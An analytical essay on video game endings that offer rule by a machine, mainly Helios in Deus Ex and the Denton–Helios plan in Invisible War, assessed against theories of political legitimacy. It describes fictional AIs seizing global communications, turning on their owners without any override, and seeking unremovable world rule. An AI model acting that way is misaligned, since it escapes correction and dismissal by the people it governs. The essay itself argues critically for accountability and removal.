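# AI-Governed Endings in Video Games: Deus Ex, Mass Effect and What Players' Choices Show

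## What does a game ask when it offers rule by a machine?

Some story-driven video games end with the player deciding who will hold power over everyone else in the game's world. In a few, one of the candidates is an artificial intelligence, or a human mind joined to one. Machine rule is government in which such a candidate holds final authority over people. The two best-known games that offer it are *Deus Ex* and *Mass Effect 3*.

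The American studio Ion Storm released *Deus Ex* in June 2000. The player controls JC Denton, an anti-terrorism agent with nanotechnology in his body, in a version of 2052 where a man-made plague is spreading and secret societies compete for control of the world. The enemy is Bob Page, a billionaire who plans to merge with Helios, an AI that has seized control of global communications. Several parties want Page stopped but disagree about what should follow. Tracer Tong, a hacker, wants Denton to blow up the hub that carries all electronic communication, so that people fall back on small city-states. Morgan Everett wants to keep ruling in secret through an elite group, the Illuminati. Helios wants to merge with Denton instead of Page and govern as a benevolent dictator.

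*Mass Effect 3*, which the Canadian studio BioWare released in March 2012, is the last game in a trilogy about Commander Shepard, a human soldier whose gender, looks and first name the player picks. Shepard fights the Reapers, a machine fleet that wipes out advanced civilisations every 50,000 years. At the end Shepard meets the Catalyst, the AI that directs the Reapers, and it offers up to three choices. Destroy kills the Reapers and all other synthetic life. Control kills Shepard and puts an AI made from Shepard's mind in command of the fleet. Synthesis turns all life, organic and synthetic, into a blend of both. In June 2012 BioWare's free Extended Cut added Refusal, in which Shepard rejects every choice and the Reapers win.

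### How a branching ending works

In a branching story, the player chooses what happens next at certain points, and the author writes a continuation for each option. If the branches never rejoin, ten successive two-way choices lead to 2^10, or 1,024, endings. Ashwell (2015), in *Standard Patterns in Choice-Based Games*, calls this structure a "time cave" and notes that a single playthrough tends to be short.

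Longer works usually let the branches rejoin. In the pattern Ashwell calls "branch and bottleneck", the plot splits, comes back together at events every player goes through, and splits again, while the software records earlier choices so that they still affect the story. A "gauntlet" has one main line, with side paths that end in death or lead quickly back. If it has several endings, they probably come from one final choice.

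*Mass Effect 3* is mostly branch and bottleneck. Decisions from the two earlier games carry over and alliances add up to a military score, but the main story always leads to the Catalyst. The score then affects which options are available and how well they turn out. *Deus Ex* ends more like a gauntlet. Its lead designer, Harvey Smith, kept the endings independent of earlier decisions because he did not want players locked into a route by choices they might not have understood. Smith's design makes it easier to infer players' opinions from the endings they choose, because everyone who reaches the last level can choose any of the plans on offer, whereas a *Mass Effect* player with a weak score may have fewer options.

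The designers chose the options on both lists, though. No ending of *Deus Ex* lets Denton call an election, and Ion Storm ran out of time to make an ending in which he sides with Page. Picking Helios shows that a player prefers it to a dark age and to the Illuminati, but not whether they would prefer it to a working parliament.

In *Deus Ex*, the player commits to an ending by completing a particular set of tasks across a huge level, and characters start arguing about dictatorship, meritocracy and feudalism long before that. The critic John Walker had misremembered the choice as a row of buttons, as he found when he replayed the game after fifteen years for Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* Choosing an ending takes effort and leaves room for second thoughts, so it is a better sign of a considered view than a click on a menu would be.

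A film's audience can approve or disapprove of an ending but has no hand in it. *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, one of the films that influenced the *Deus Ex* story, is about a defence computer that takes over the world, but its viewers don't believe they helped put the computer in charge. Robson and Meskin (2016), in *Videogames as Self-involving Interactive Fictions*, argue that a player's actions make things true about the player, within the fiction of that particular playing. Their main evidence is how people ordinarily talk. If Bill plays as Spider-Man and defeats Galactus, a friend watching can naturally tell Bill that he beat Galactus, but she can't say that she did, and it would be very odd to say the same to somebody watching television. Walker also talks this way, saying "I went for merging with Helios". Robson and Meskin think their account also helps to explain why, as the philosophers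 Florian Cova and Amanda Garcia had noticed, films and novels very rarely have several endings, while fictions that give the audience a part to play often do.

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in *Narrative video game aesthetics and egocentric ethics*, takes the idea further and finds parallels between such play and first-person moral deliberation, in which people ask what they themselves ought to do. If that is right, choosing an ending resembles making a moral judgement. But on Robson and Meskin's own account, the player of a game with a named hero imagines being that hero, much as a child imagines being Superman rather than being herself with the power of flight. Someone who has played Shepard as a ruthless officer for three games may choose Control because this Shepard would. Such a choice is evidence about the character the player has built, and only indirectly about the player's politics. Players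 can also reload a saved game and try the other endings, so the decision has far smaller consequences for them than for the people in the story.

### Three offers that look alike

The phrase "rule by a machine" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the machine.

In the simplest form of machine rule, an AI governs alone and no human mind shares in its decisions. Colossus rules this way, and so, in effect, does Helios before any merger. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* recounts that Helios has already ordered the police in Hong Kong to clear the roadblocks and outlaw the triads. The obvious worry is what the AI wants and whether it understands the people it rules.

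A merged ruler is supposed to answer that worry. One human joins with the AI, and the resulting mind governs everyone else. Helios offers this to Denton. The Control ending is similar, except that Shepard dies and an AI made from Shepard's mind takes over. The doubts are now about the human half: whose values went in, who picked that person, and how much of the person is left. In both games that person is the player's own hero, which surely makes the offer easier to accept than it would be for a citizen of Hong Kong who had never heard of JC Denton.

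Universal merger goes further and is meant to remove the gap between ruler and ruled. If every mind is part of the same whole, nobody is outside it to give orders. Synthesis fits here, at least insofar as it changes everyone, but the 2003 sequel *Deus Ex: Invisible War* has a clearer example. In PC Gamer's summary, Denton and his brother plan to spread microscopic machines that would prepare every human body for augmentation, then link everybody in a shared consciousness, on the theory that true equality would follow. Instead of accepting a ruler, people have to accept a change to their own bodies and minds that somebody else has chosen for them. Their contentment afterwards would not prove much, since the change may have produced it. Whoever designs the link may also keep power over it.

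A player who likes one of these arrangements could easily dislike the others, so any tally that adds them together as "pro-AI" endings is hard to interpret.

### Where a right to rule comes from

Philosophers use the word legitimacy for the right to rule, as distinct from the power or skill to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts legitimate authority with de facto authority, which is effective because people go along with it, whether or not it has any right to their obedience. Helios has de facto authority over the Hong Kong police. The encyclopedia's entry on authority also distinguishes the right to rule from morally justified coercion, so force against Page or the Reapers could be entirely justified without giving anybody a right to govern afterwards.

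The word also has a descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. In this sense a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is, whether from tradition, faith in the ruler or trust in its legality. Choices in games are at most evidence about belief, and could never establish that machine rule is legitimate in the normative sense. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites against Weber, draws attention to the beliefs that matter most here, which are about what any government would need in order to be justified rather than about particular governments. Someone who turns Helios down because nobody elected it shows a belief of this general kind.

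One long tradition holds that consent confers the right to rule. John Locke argued that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. David Hume answered that actual states have almost always begun in violence, and many later writers have settled for hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under ideal conditions. This standard suits a benevolent dictator, who can always claim that the subjects would have agreed if they had understood. John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, objects that hypothetical consent shows at most that a government is morally defensible, and that only actual consent makes it legitimate. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further than consent, arguing that citizens have to take an active part in justifying their laws and that no representative can exercise their will for them.

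Others look to results. Jeremy Bentham held that a law's legitimacy depends on whether it contributes to the citizens' happiness. Plato thought that those who know best and can rule accordingly should be in charge. Joseph Raz's version probably gives the most support to rule by a machine. He holds that an authority is normally justified if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by working things out for themselves. A ruler that knew far more than its subjects about medicine or the economy might easily meet that standard. Critics reply that this confuses having reason to believe an expert with having a duty to obey a ruler, since knowing the right answer does not by itself entitle anyone to impose it. Raz answers that the objection proves only that knowledge is not enough, and that a legitimate ruler may still need it.

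Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, a paper about the European Union, distinguish input, output and throughput. Input is political participation and a government's responsiveness to it. Output is how well the policies work. Throughput is the quality of the process that turns input into output, which they judge by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They argue that a good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, although a corrupt one can discredit both. By contrast, scholars often assume that input and output can trade off, so that good results offset thin participation.

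### Five tests for a ruler

From these sources come five tests, and they apply to a king or a committee as much as to an AI.

1. Competence. The ruler has to know enough, and reason well enough, to govern well. This is the demand that Plato and the friends of good results have in common, and the one on which a superhuman machine looks strongest.
2. Good motive. It has to aim at the good of the ruled. Bob Page is a capable man, which is exactly why he is dangerous.
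3. Consent of the ruled. The people under the ruler have to agree to it and, if Rousseau is right, go on taking part. The hero's agreement is not theirs. Every ending in these games has trouble here, including those without a machine ruler, because Denton would be switching off the world's communications on his own say-so too.
4. Accountability. In the definition that Schmidt and Wood adopt, this means giving information about one's actions, submitting to discussion of it, and facing possible rewards or sanctions. For the holder of final authority the sanction that counts is removal. A ruler that nobody can dismiss may still explain itself, but only for as long as it cares to.
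5. Constancy. It has to stay competent, well-meaning and answerable. Defenders of the United States Constitution in the 1780s already treated this as a separate problem: first find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, then take precautions to keep them virtuous while in office. Death limits the damage when a human ruler goes bad. An AI may never die, and a merged mind may drift a long way from the person who agreed to the merger.

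How much each test matters depends on which political theory one holds. Someone who judges by results alone cares about competence, good motive and constancy, and values elections or powers of removal only if they help to secure those three qualities. For a follower of Locke or Rousseau, a ruler could have all three in full and still be a usurper. Two players can therefore both merge with Helios, one believing that it would have a right to rule and the other believing that it would have no such right but would still be better than Bob Page.

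## What does Helios offer in Deus Ex?

Helios grew out of police software. The Deus Ex Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, reconstructs its history from the game's dialogue. The United Nations ran a surveillance system called Echelon III, which could intercept the world's messages but had difficulty picking out the subversive ones from terabytes of traffic. Morgan Everett, the Illuminati's leader, designed an AI called Daedalus to find them. The US National Security Agency routed global communications through Daedalus at Area 51, the secret base where the game ends, although officially the project had failed after using up a great deal of public money. Everett tells Denton that "a blip of his code runs on every communication device on the planet". By 2052 Majestic 12, Bob Page's secret organisation, is using Daedalus.

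Daedalus turned against Majestic 12 by following its programmers' instructions. They had told it to fight terrorist organisations and given it no override. The authorities had stretched the definition of terrorist to include groups that merely resisted, and Majestic 12 really did use terror. Daedalus therefore classed its owners as terrorists, along with the NSF (an American secessionist militia) and Silhouette (a French resistance group). It cut off surveillance to UNATCO, the United Nations force that employs Denton and secretly serves Majestic 12, and then helped Denton escape from a cell. When Denton describes this as a rebellion, Everett calls it "more of a pattern-matching error".

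Page replied with Icarus, a modified version of Daedalus that he expected to control. Everett, Page's former mentor, wanted Daedalus to destroy Icarus, and he had Denton connect the two AIs through a military network. They fused into Helios instead. Page had been listening through the Aquinas Protocol, the system that carried the world's electronic traffic, and he wanted them to fuse. Sam Carter, a friend of Denton's from UNATCO, wasn't sure that Page had won. He said that if parts of Daedalus were still active, Page's control was probably "less than absolute".

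In the opening scene of *Deus Ex*, Page looks forward to a new age in which he and his deputy will be kings, "Or better than kings. Gods." Documents in the last levels reveal what he has in mind. A technician reports that Page wants to be interfaced with Helios as soon as the final tests finish, in five or six hours, and adds that it may not be a good idea. In another email, an engineer describes a hole in the Aquinas encryption that would let anyone who knew about it read all the traffic and rewrite whole messages. A man joined to Helios might therefore know what everyone else writes and control what they read.

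Helios wants to merge with Denton rather than Bob Page. "You are ready. I do not wish to wait for Bob Page," it tells Denton, in dialogue that PC Gamer quotes. Taken literally, this means that Denton can merge now and Page can't. Fans have looked for a better reason. A contributor to TV Tropes, a collaborative catalogue of storytelling devices, suggests that Daedalus existed to identify threats to world order and Icarus to set up a new one, so an AI with both directives would see Page as a threat to the new order. The essayist nulltheorem, in *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, thinks that Helios needs moral judgement and that Denton shows he has some by arguing back. Either could be right, but players who believe that Helios picked Denton for his conscience are making an inference that flatters them.

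### Morpheus and the wish to be watched

The game foreshadows this offer in Everett's house in Paris, where Morpheus, the prototype for Daedalus, is kept behind a locked door. Everett used to show Morpheus to guests as a parlour trick, having it tell them about themselves. When Denton asks what else it knows about him, it says, "Everything that can be known."

In lines collected by the Deus Ex Wiki, Morpheus argues that people want others to observe, understand and judge them, and that without this desire groups could not hold together and civilisation would not exist. God once met this need, and then fame did, because famous people are observed and judged by others. Morpheus says data-mining can now meet it too, and that people will end up worshipping the self-aware systems they have built to watch them. It tells Denton that "God was a dream of good government" and that people will soon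 make their God with their "own hands".

If true, this psychological claim explains why people might accept a ruler like Helios, but that would give Helios legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense. The claim also conflates several wants, since someone can want a friend's understanding or a crowd's applause without wanting a stranger to search their phone calls.

A more familiar defence of surveillance appears earlier in the game, in an essay by the UNATCO agent Anna Navarre. She argues that when one maniac with a microbe can wipe out a city, "every citizen of the world must be placed under surveillance", with cameras at every intersection and software reading every letter and transaction. In return, people could walk alone at night and sleep with their doors open. Navarre treats surveillance as a means to safety, so a reader can ask whether it works and whether the safety is worth having.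 Morpheus has the much stranger idea that people want to be watched for its own sake, which makes Helios look like something they have been longing for.

Everett's notebook, also in the room, is less reassuring. He writes that Morpheus has been moody lately and he cannot find out why. Morpheus would need a system orders of magnitude more complex than itself to predict its own behaviour, he adds. He is reluctant to run a full set of tests because Morpheus might find them unpleasant. Morpheus is the crude ancestor of Helios, and its designer already can't say what it will be like next month, which is an early reason to doubt that Helios would pass the test of constancy.

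The meeting with Morpheus is also optional, so some players who merged with Helios had never heard Morpheus's argument. Others may have had it in mind when they agreed.

### Helios's argument

Helios makes its case to Denton when they meet in Area 51. In nulltheorem's account of the exchange, Helios begins by issuing instructions. When Denton calls it just a machine, it argues that human beings invented the checks and balances of democracy because they recognised how unfit they were to govern themselves without structure. Helios considers itself a more advanced solution, able to make decisions without the unpredictability of organic beings. Denton objects that democratic competition is valuable even when it is messy and unstable, because the struggle lets people work through their disagreements. Neither persuades the other, and Denton leaves saying he will think about it.

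Helios does want something from an organic being, however. "With human understanding and network access," it says, "we can administrate the world." Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings are unfit to govern themselves without a system that makes up for their failings.
2. Democratic checks and balances are such a system, but an unstable one, because they still depend on human beings.
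3. Helios can see everything that passes through the world's network and can process all of it.
4. Helios lacks human understanding.
5. Denton can supply that understanding by merging with it.
6. Therefore the merged mind should govern.

The history behind the first two premises is fair enough. The defenders of the American constitution did think that rulers needed precautions against their own failings, but they concluded that nobody should hold power without someone else in a position to resist. Helios agrees with them about human failings but removes the safeguard, since a merged ruler would answer to no legislature or court. To argue from human fallibility to a single unchecked ruler, Helios must also assume that this ruler will not be fallible in any way that matters.

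Daedalus's history makes that hard to believe. Helios combines Daedalus with Page's modified copy of it. Daedalus had access to the whole world's traffic but still worked from a definition of terrorism that its owners had corrupted. Players may remember the mistake fondly because it saved Denton, but the same list also included two resistance groups that were fighting Majestic 12, and Denton immediately asks Everett whether the Illuminati are on it too. Access to all that traffic doesn't help much if the categories are wrong, and nobody can correct them in a system without overrides.

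Helios argues for a decision-maker free of organic beings, yet it asks to merge with one. It could reply that these fit together because it wants Denton's understanding of what people care about, without the weakness and disorder that usually come with it. But the dialogue doesn't explain how a merger would separate them. If Denton's whole mind goes in, so do his grudges, and he has spent the past few days shooting people. If only part of it goes in, Helios would have to choose which part, since there is no one else to do it.

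The verb "administrate" also leaves Denton's role unclear. An administrator carries out aims that somebody else has set, and Helios doesn't make clear whether Denton would set them or advise an AI that had already set them. PC Gamer similarly asks how much control the AI would give him. In Rock Paper Shotgun, John Walker calls the result a "three-part benevolent dictatorship", presumably counting Daedalus, Icarus and Denton, which would put the human in the minority.

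When Denton asks what will happen to him, Helios answers, "You will be who you will be. We are our choices." The University of Warwick's *Non Linear Narratives, a Deus Ex Machina?* quotes the next sentence, in which Helios says that "we can choose to lead humanity away from this darkness". Nulltheorem takes this to mean that a self is made up of its choices, so Denton would survive as the merged being's moral character. That is a respectable view of personal identity, but Helios's reply is evasive because Denton needs to know whether the merged being will still have his values, and "You will be who you will be" doesn't tell him.

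Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would need another premise, that whoever would govern best ought to govern. Plato would accept it, but a follower of Locke would point out that the people being governed appear in the argument only as the failures in the first premise.

### Everett's conspiracy and Tong's dark age

Everett wants Denton to kill Page but leave the rest of the base intact, including Helios, because "they can be made to serve us". He would keep the surveillance machine as a tool rather than let it rule. He and Denton would "rule the world in secret, with an invisible hand". When Denton wonders whether it is time to end the tyranny for everyone, Everett answers that there is "such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy".

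PC Gamer develops this into a full defence, arguing that government operates at a level most people don't understand, so democracy rewards the most superficially appealing demagogue. Meanwhile, it adds, a committee of clever people has been secretly running things, and violent crime has fallen while education and the quality of life have improved. There would also be no supreme ruler. That is a real advantage over Helios, because a committee's members can at least restrain one another.

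Everett's papers are evidence against the Illuminati's compassion. In one email, a scientist answers his enquiry about cloning people who could tolerate nanotechnology. The scientist suggests using data that the Illuminati gathered during smallpox vaccinations in the 1940s to find suitable couples, who would raise the clones under supervision. Denton himself came out of similar research. Everett shows little compassion to a fellow member of the Illuminati either. He keeps Lucius DeBeers, an older member, in frozen suspension. When DeBeers complains, Everett allows an assistant to adjust his life support by no more than a degree, "as I don't want him thawing out". TV Tropes notes that Page's AI, Icarus, warns Denton that the Illuminati's friendliness is an act and that they are no better than Majestic 12. Icarus is not a neutral source, but its warning has merit because people can't dismiss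 a government that they don't know exists.

Tracer Tong wants to destroy the hub because he thinks that removing Page would only pass Page's power to the next man. The Aquinas Protocol, which began as a surveillance system, has given Page the power to censor all media. As long as technology has global reach, Tong says, "someone will have the world in the palm of his hand". Under his plan, city-states would provide "government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens" after the hub is destroyed. Denton protests that another Stone Age would hardly be an improvement, and Tong says that he has nothing so drastic in mind.

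Tong's argument is a better reply to Helios than any of Denton's. Helios believes that seeing the whole network qualifies it to rule, but Tong thinks this view makes the office too dangerous for anyone to hold. His plan needs no virtuous ruler or successful merger, so it can't fail because someone turns out to be wicked, but it can fail in other ways. PC Gamer lists small wars and bad schooling among the probable results. A contributor to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex* adds that the plan would destroy the infrastructure needed to distribute, in time, the plague cure that Tong has worked hard to find. People who would die of that plague, the Gray Death, in a free city-state might well prefer Helios.

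### What the player does

All three plans take place on the same map. GameBanshee's walkthrough *Merge with Helios AI Ending* describes Sector 4 of Area 51 as three floors stacked around Page's location. In the Deus Ex Wiki's account, the player's actions there suit each plan rather well.

To merge with Helios, the player unlocks the uplinks, switches on the primary router and goes to meet the AI. The sergeant guarding the Aquinas Substation has written orders to let no one touch the routers, so the player gives Helios the access that Majestic 12 was withholding. For Tong, the player cuts off the coolant to the antimatter reactors, disables the failsafes and sets off a meltdown that destroys the base and Helios and kills Page. For Everett, the player shuts down four blue fusion reactors and throws a final switch, which kills Page. Page had demanded all four reactors for his own merger, although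 the technician who had to connect them thought any one could probably power the whole complex for a month.

Only the Helios route ends with a conversation in which the player's ally has to persuade Denton. The other two routes end with sabotage, and Denton shows his agreement by carrying it out.

Each ending closes with a quotation. The merger ending uses Voltaire's remark that if there were no God, it would be necessary to invent him, which echoes Morpheus's prophecy. The line endorses the merger less than it first seems to, because in the 1768 poem it comes from, Voltaire goes on to warn kings who oppress the innocent that an avenger in heaven is watching them. God is useful in the poem because he is above the king. Once Denton merges with Helios, the invented god and the king are the same person, so nobody is above the king.

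Everett's ending quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven". Satan speaks the line, so the comparison is unflattering to Denton, but it fits his choice because he has turned down a place in a perfectly administered world to help run a bad one. Tong's ending quotes the poet Kahlil Gibran, who says that yesterday we obeyed kings and "today we kneel only to truth". This is easily the kindest of the three quotations, although the ending it accompanies brings a worldwide blackout.

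### The endings that are missing

Of the three plans, Tong's leaves the most room for elections. PC Gamer credits it with giving power to the people, but when Tong pitches it to Denton, he talks about craftsmen and the scale of government and doesn't mention a vote. It is odd that no ending restores elected government, because Denton defends democratic competition to Helios but then has no way to act on it. Some people in the game's world might help him. News reports in *Deus Ex* describe the governors of Colorado, Texas and California refusing to comply with martial law, and a general who loses his command after declaring that his troops will not use lethal force on unarmed civilians. No character suggests contacting them. One of the few people to speak in favour of democracy is the director of UNATCO, who complains that agitators are mocking the United Nations' plan for a "one-world democracy".

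Warren Spector, the project's director, has always maintained that the game takes no side. His *Postmortem: Ion Storm's Deus Ex*, from December 2000, six months after the release, described it as a game about "player expression" that accepted players as collaborators. He went further in interviews for its 25th anniversary, which PC Gamer reported in *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*. "What I think is the right future for humanity is irrelevant," he said, adding that what mattered was what each player thought. He thinks people who want to make a statement should write a book or make a film.

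Joshua Wolens, who wrote the article, isn't convinced that this is possible or even desirable. He argues that a team's politics will show in the world it depicts and the choices it allows. He considers *Deus Ex* a fairly liberal game despite its radical characters, and cites Denton's line that "when due process fails us, we really do live in a world of terror". The endings support his general point better than they support his view that the game is liberal. None of them offers a plan with courts and elections, which a liberal who cares about due process would want. The closing quotations also show a preference, since it is hard to stay neutral between endings when one quotes Satan and another quotes a lover of truth. Spector may well have kept his preferences to himself, but his team still decided which endings players could choose.

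That list changed considerably during development. In *Shooter: Majestic Revelations*, an early concept for the game, Denton could merge with an AI called Adam on a space station named Helios. A later plan replaced Adam with Ada, whom the player had to stop in the final task. The designers' notes, quoted on the Deus Ex Wiki, describe Ada as "an AI that wanted to become 'benevolent' world dictator", with sceptical quotation marks around "benevolent". In the released game, the player could once again choose benevolent dictatorship, so the villain's ambition became a possible happy ending, apparently with little change.

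Spector had also wanted a fourth ending, with Page, but Ion Storm ran out of time to make it. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, it would presumably have meant killing Everett and letting Page merge with Helios. A trace of it remains in the finished game, where Page pleads with Denton and offers him total control of Europe, but the player can't accept.

For anyone trying to learn from players' choices, Page's merger with Helios is the most regrettable of the cuts. It would have given Helios the same view of the network and the same processing power as the merger with Denton, so the main difference would have been the man involved. Some players would have picked Page just to see the villain win. Even so, the difference in how often players chose each merger would have given some idea of how far they trusted the machine and how far they trusted JC Denton, the character they control, and so themselves.

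## Can a machine that reads every mind be democratic?

The sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, takes place in 2072, twenty years after JC Denton's choice at Area 51. Denton has merged with Helios and now wants to connect every human mind to it, so that it can govern by what it learns from them. He calls this a democracy, whereas he previously offered the world a benevolent dictator.

### Three endings at once

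Ion Storm first had to decide which of the original endings had happened. According to GameSpot's 2003 preview of the *Deus Ex* sequel, the answer was "All three of them." In the official guide's version, which the Deus Ex Wiki quotes, Denton destroyed the telecommunications network, merged with Helios and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati, but the merger went wrong and left him in a coma-like state. The loss of the network set off the Collapse, a long period of war and depression. Harvey Smith, who had moved up from lead designer to director, thought the combination was more interesting than any single ending.

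A commenter in Slashdot's discussion of the *Deus Ex* sequel objected that Denton couldn't have done several things at once, so none of the endings had really happened. Years later, the interviewer in PC Gamer's *writing Deus Ex* remarked that the sequel had "decided to just pretend they all happened".

The commenter was right about the Helios ending. Players who chose it were choosing a government that never took power, so the sequel can't show whether the benevolent dictatorship would have worked.

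It doesn't fairly test Tracer Tong's plan either. PC Gamer reads the Collapse as Ion Storm's verdict on Tong: aggressive corporations took over where he had hoped for self-governing communities, and they left the poor in slums outside walled enclaves. But Tong's city-states also had to contend with the surviving Illuminati. Their new leaders, Chad Dumier and Nicolette DuClare, secretly run both the World Trade Organization, which governs the enclaves, and its supposed enemy, a religion called the Order, while people take sides between the two.

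### ApostleCorp's plan

The player controls Alex D, a younger clone from the programme that produced Denton. ApostleCorp, the organisation around Denton and his brother Paul, has secretly been running the academy where Alex trained. Alex finds Denton in Antarctica, revives him and hears what he intends to do. The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex*, on a wiki that collects unused material from games, reproduces an early draft of this conversation, which may differ in places from the finished game. In the draft, the plan goes like this:

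1. Modify every body. Biomods are microscopic machines that give people new abilities, but only one person in twenty can tolerate the approved kind. ApostleCorp's version seems able to adapt anybody. Denton will distribute it worldwide from a node of the old communications network beneath Liberty Island in New York.
2. Connect every mind. Once people are enhanced they can merge with Helios, using terminals in their homes that Denton compares to "very advanced voting booths".
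3. Find out what each person wants. Helios processes attitudes to major legislation every day or more often, and comes to have "a deep understanding of every person's life and opinions".
4. Govern by that knowledge. Helios does the legislative, executive and judicial work of the whole world.

At Area 51, Helios offered itself as a better ruler for people too flawed to rule themselves. Denton now proposes to remove those flaws. He tells Alex that free societies have always treated human nature as something cruel that has to be controlled, and that the separation of powers exists only to frustrate ambitious individuals. He argues that government could be much simpler if everyone had a healthy, knowledgeable and emotionally sound mind.

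Alex says this sounds like putting everyone on antidepressants, and asks whether that is freedom. Denton asks whether it is freedom when one child is born poor while a wealthy child is trained, educated and genetically enhanced. This is his best point, because nobody consents to the upbringing that forms their mind, and in his world money largely decides who gets a good one. But it only supports offering free biomods to anyone who wants them, and Denton also means to give them to people who don't. When Alex suggests getting rid of the divisive technologies instead, Denton answers that this leads to intolerance and pogroms. He doesn't consider any option between getting rid of the technologies and giving everyone biomods.

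He also borrows an idea from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of early American democracy. Tocqueville argued that people rely on general ideas because their minds are too limited to consider every case, while God doesn't need them because he sees each individual in detail. Denton thinks Helios could judge people in the same way. He has a point, since a minimum driving age keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets plenty of reckless adults onto it. But general rules also restrain whoever applies them, because a citizen can point to the rule and to how the neighbours were treated. Someone judged individually by a mind that nobody can follow has very little to appeal to.

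The treatment has a poor safety record, too. Paul nearly died of an earlier version, and his colleagues froze him to save his life. The evidence that it now works comes from Alex and a few fellow trainees, who didn't know they were test subjects. "You've been an experiment since the day you were born," the academy's director tells Alex. Denton plans to go straight from these few trainees to ten billion people.

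### The ending and its three rivals

The factions meet on Liberty Island, where the player can side with any of them regardless of earlier choices. According to GameBanshee's walkthrough, Alex carries out Denton's plan by talking to him and then using the Helios uplink machine. The biomods spread, and Helios gains access to all human thought and uses it to govern. The entry on the *Deus Ex* sequel in Tropedia, a fan-written wiki, describes the results as perfect health, world peace, prosperity for all, and a "perfect democracy" in which every vote rests on an educated opinion.

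The Illuminati would build a surveillance state that controls communication and the economy. In the draft script DuClare promises people "a sense of freedom and a prosperous world", which she considers about the best that can be achieved in practice. Dumier adds that the average citizen in a society of billions is never free anyway, because one person is so small beside the government. The Templars, religious militants who want to purge the human body of biomods, would set up a theocracy and persecute anyone they think impure. The Omar are black marketeers who have fused themselves into a collective organism. If Alex kills all the other leaders, they inherit the earth after two centuries of war have ruined it.

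ApostleCorp doesn't need much legitimacy to look attractive when the alternatives include a theocracy and a wasteland. As in the first game, no ending restores elected government. Players come closest to rejecting every would-be ruler by killing them all, which leads to the worst result.

Dumier warns Alex that Helios devoured Denton's mind long ago and that a disguised machine intelligence may be pursuing its own agenda. According to Tropedia, he is wrong, but a player heading for the Helios ending can't hear the dialogue that proves this. GameBanshee reports that players can reach the Omar ending by destroying the uplink machine, after which Denton returns as a mortal man and attacks. Players who put Helios in charge therefore do so without knowing whether Denton's mind survives.

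### Being known and having a say

Denton could fairly reply that elections convey people's preferences very badly. A voter gets one mark on a ballot every few years to express her views on taxes, schools and war, and she may dislike half of what her chosen party intends to do. If she doesn't vote, her views don't count at all. Daily consultation would convey far more information. Rousseau, who distrusted representatives, might even have preferred it to a parliament.

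Helios could know what people want without being bound by it. A patient has a say in an operation only if the surgeon must stop when the patient refuses, and nothing in Denton's plan obliges Helios to follow people's wishes in this way. It would make the laws, carry them out, judge disputes about them and count the votes. Denton never mentions whether the electorate could vote to switch Helios off, and without that power the daily votes are closer to an opinion poll.

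Even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants doesn't settle what to do. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose three citizens rank three uses for some public money:

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |
| Ben | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
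| Carla | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |

Two of the three people prefer hospitals to schools, two prefer schools to roads, and two prefer roads to hospitals. Whichever Helios funds, a majority would prefer another option. Helios could choose between them by weighing how strongly each person feels, which no ballot can measure. That might well be fairer than a majority vote, but it would be a new constitutional rule chosen by Helios.

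The plan also assumes that people already have opinions for Helios to read. But people often form their opinions by arguing with one another, as Denton told Helios in 2052 when he defended the struggle of democratic politics. By 2072 he finds the West's pride in its agencies and procedures comical. He may have reconsidered his old view during his years under the ice, or the merger may have changed it. It is hard to see how he could tell which, since he describes himself as a single consciousness in which no distinction between man and machine is possible.

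When Alex asks about people who don't want anyone looking into their minds, Denton replies that on reflection Alex will see the arrangement is for the best. Alex rightly responds, "You didn't answer my question." Democracies keep ballots secret so that nobody in power can punish voters for their choices. Helios would know that a citizen had turned against it before she told a friend, so no opposition could organise in secret. The danger would shrink if Helios learned only what people chose to enter at a terminal, but it would then lose the deep understanding that is supposed to make it better than a parliament.

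Alex also asks what will happen if some people resist, and Denton is confident that they "will recognize true equality". By then, though, the treatment will have altered the judgement they would use to assess it. Education changes people's minds too, but a graduate's gratitude still counts as evidence because graduates quite often turn against their schools, and they can be compared with people who were educated elsewhere or hardly at all. If citizens could disconnect from Helios, and some did, the agreement of those who stayed would count for a good deal. Denton's plan gives them no way to disconnect and leaves nobody unmodified for comparison.

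A machine that reads minds could probably serve a democracy if people joined it voluntarily, could leave, and kept the power to overrule or dismiss it. Denton offers none of those conditions. Alex calls Denton's plan "enlightened despotism", and Denton doesn't really dispute it, saying only that all governments have power.

### Wark's two axes

The media theorist McKenzie Wark is kinder to ApostleCorp. In *Gamer Theory*, put online in 2006, Wark arranges the four endings as two pairs of opposites. The first pair sets the human against technology. The Templars reject any mixing of body and machine, while the Omar have let the machine absorb the body. The second pair sets hierarchy against democracy. Under the Illuminati, all communication passes through a controlling power, whereas ApostleCorp wants all bodies to communicate equally with machines.

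The scheme explains why the endings feel like a set. It also explains ApostleCorp's appeal, because people who are equally connected to Helios are equal to one another. But everything they communicate passes through Helios, which also makes the laws, so by Wark's own definition ApostleCorp also belongs at the hierarchical end. Wark also argues that the four endings are the only possibilities conceivable within "gamespace", Wark's name for a world that has come to resemble a game. An ordinary elected government that leaves biomods to individual choice would be a fifth possibility.

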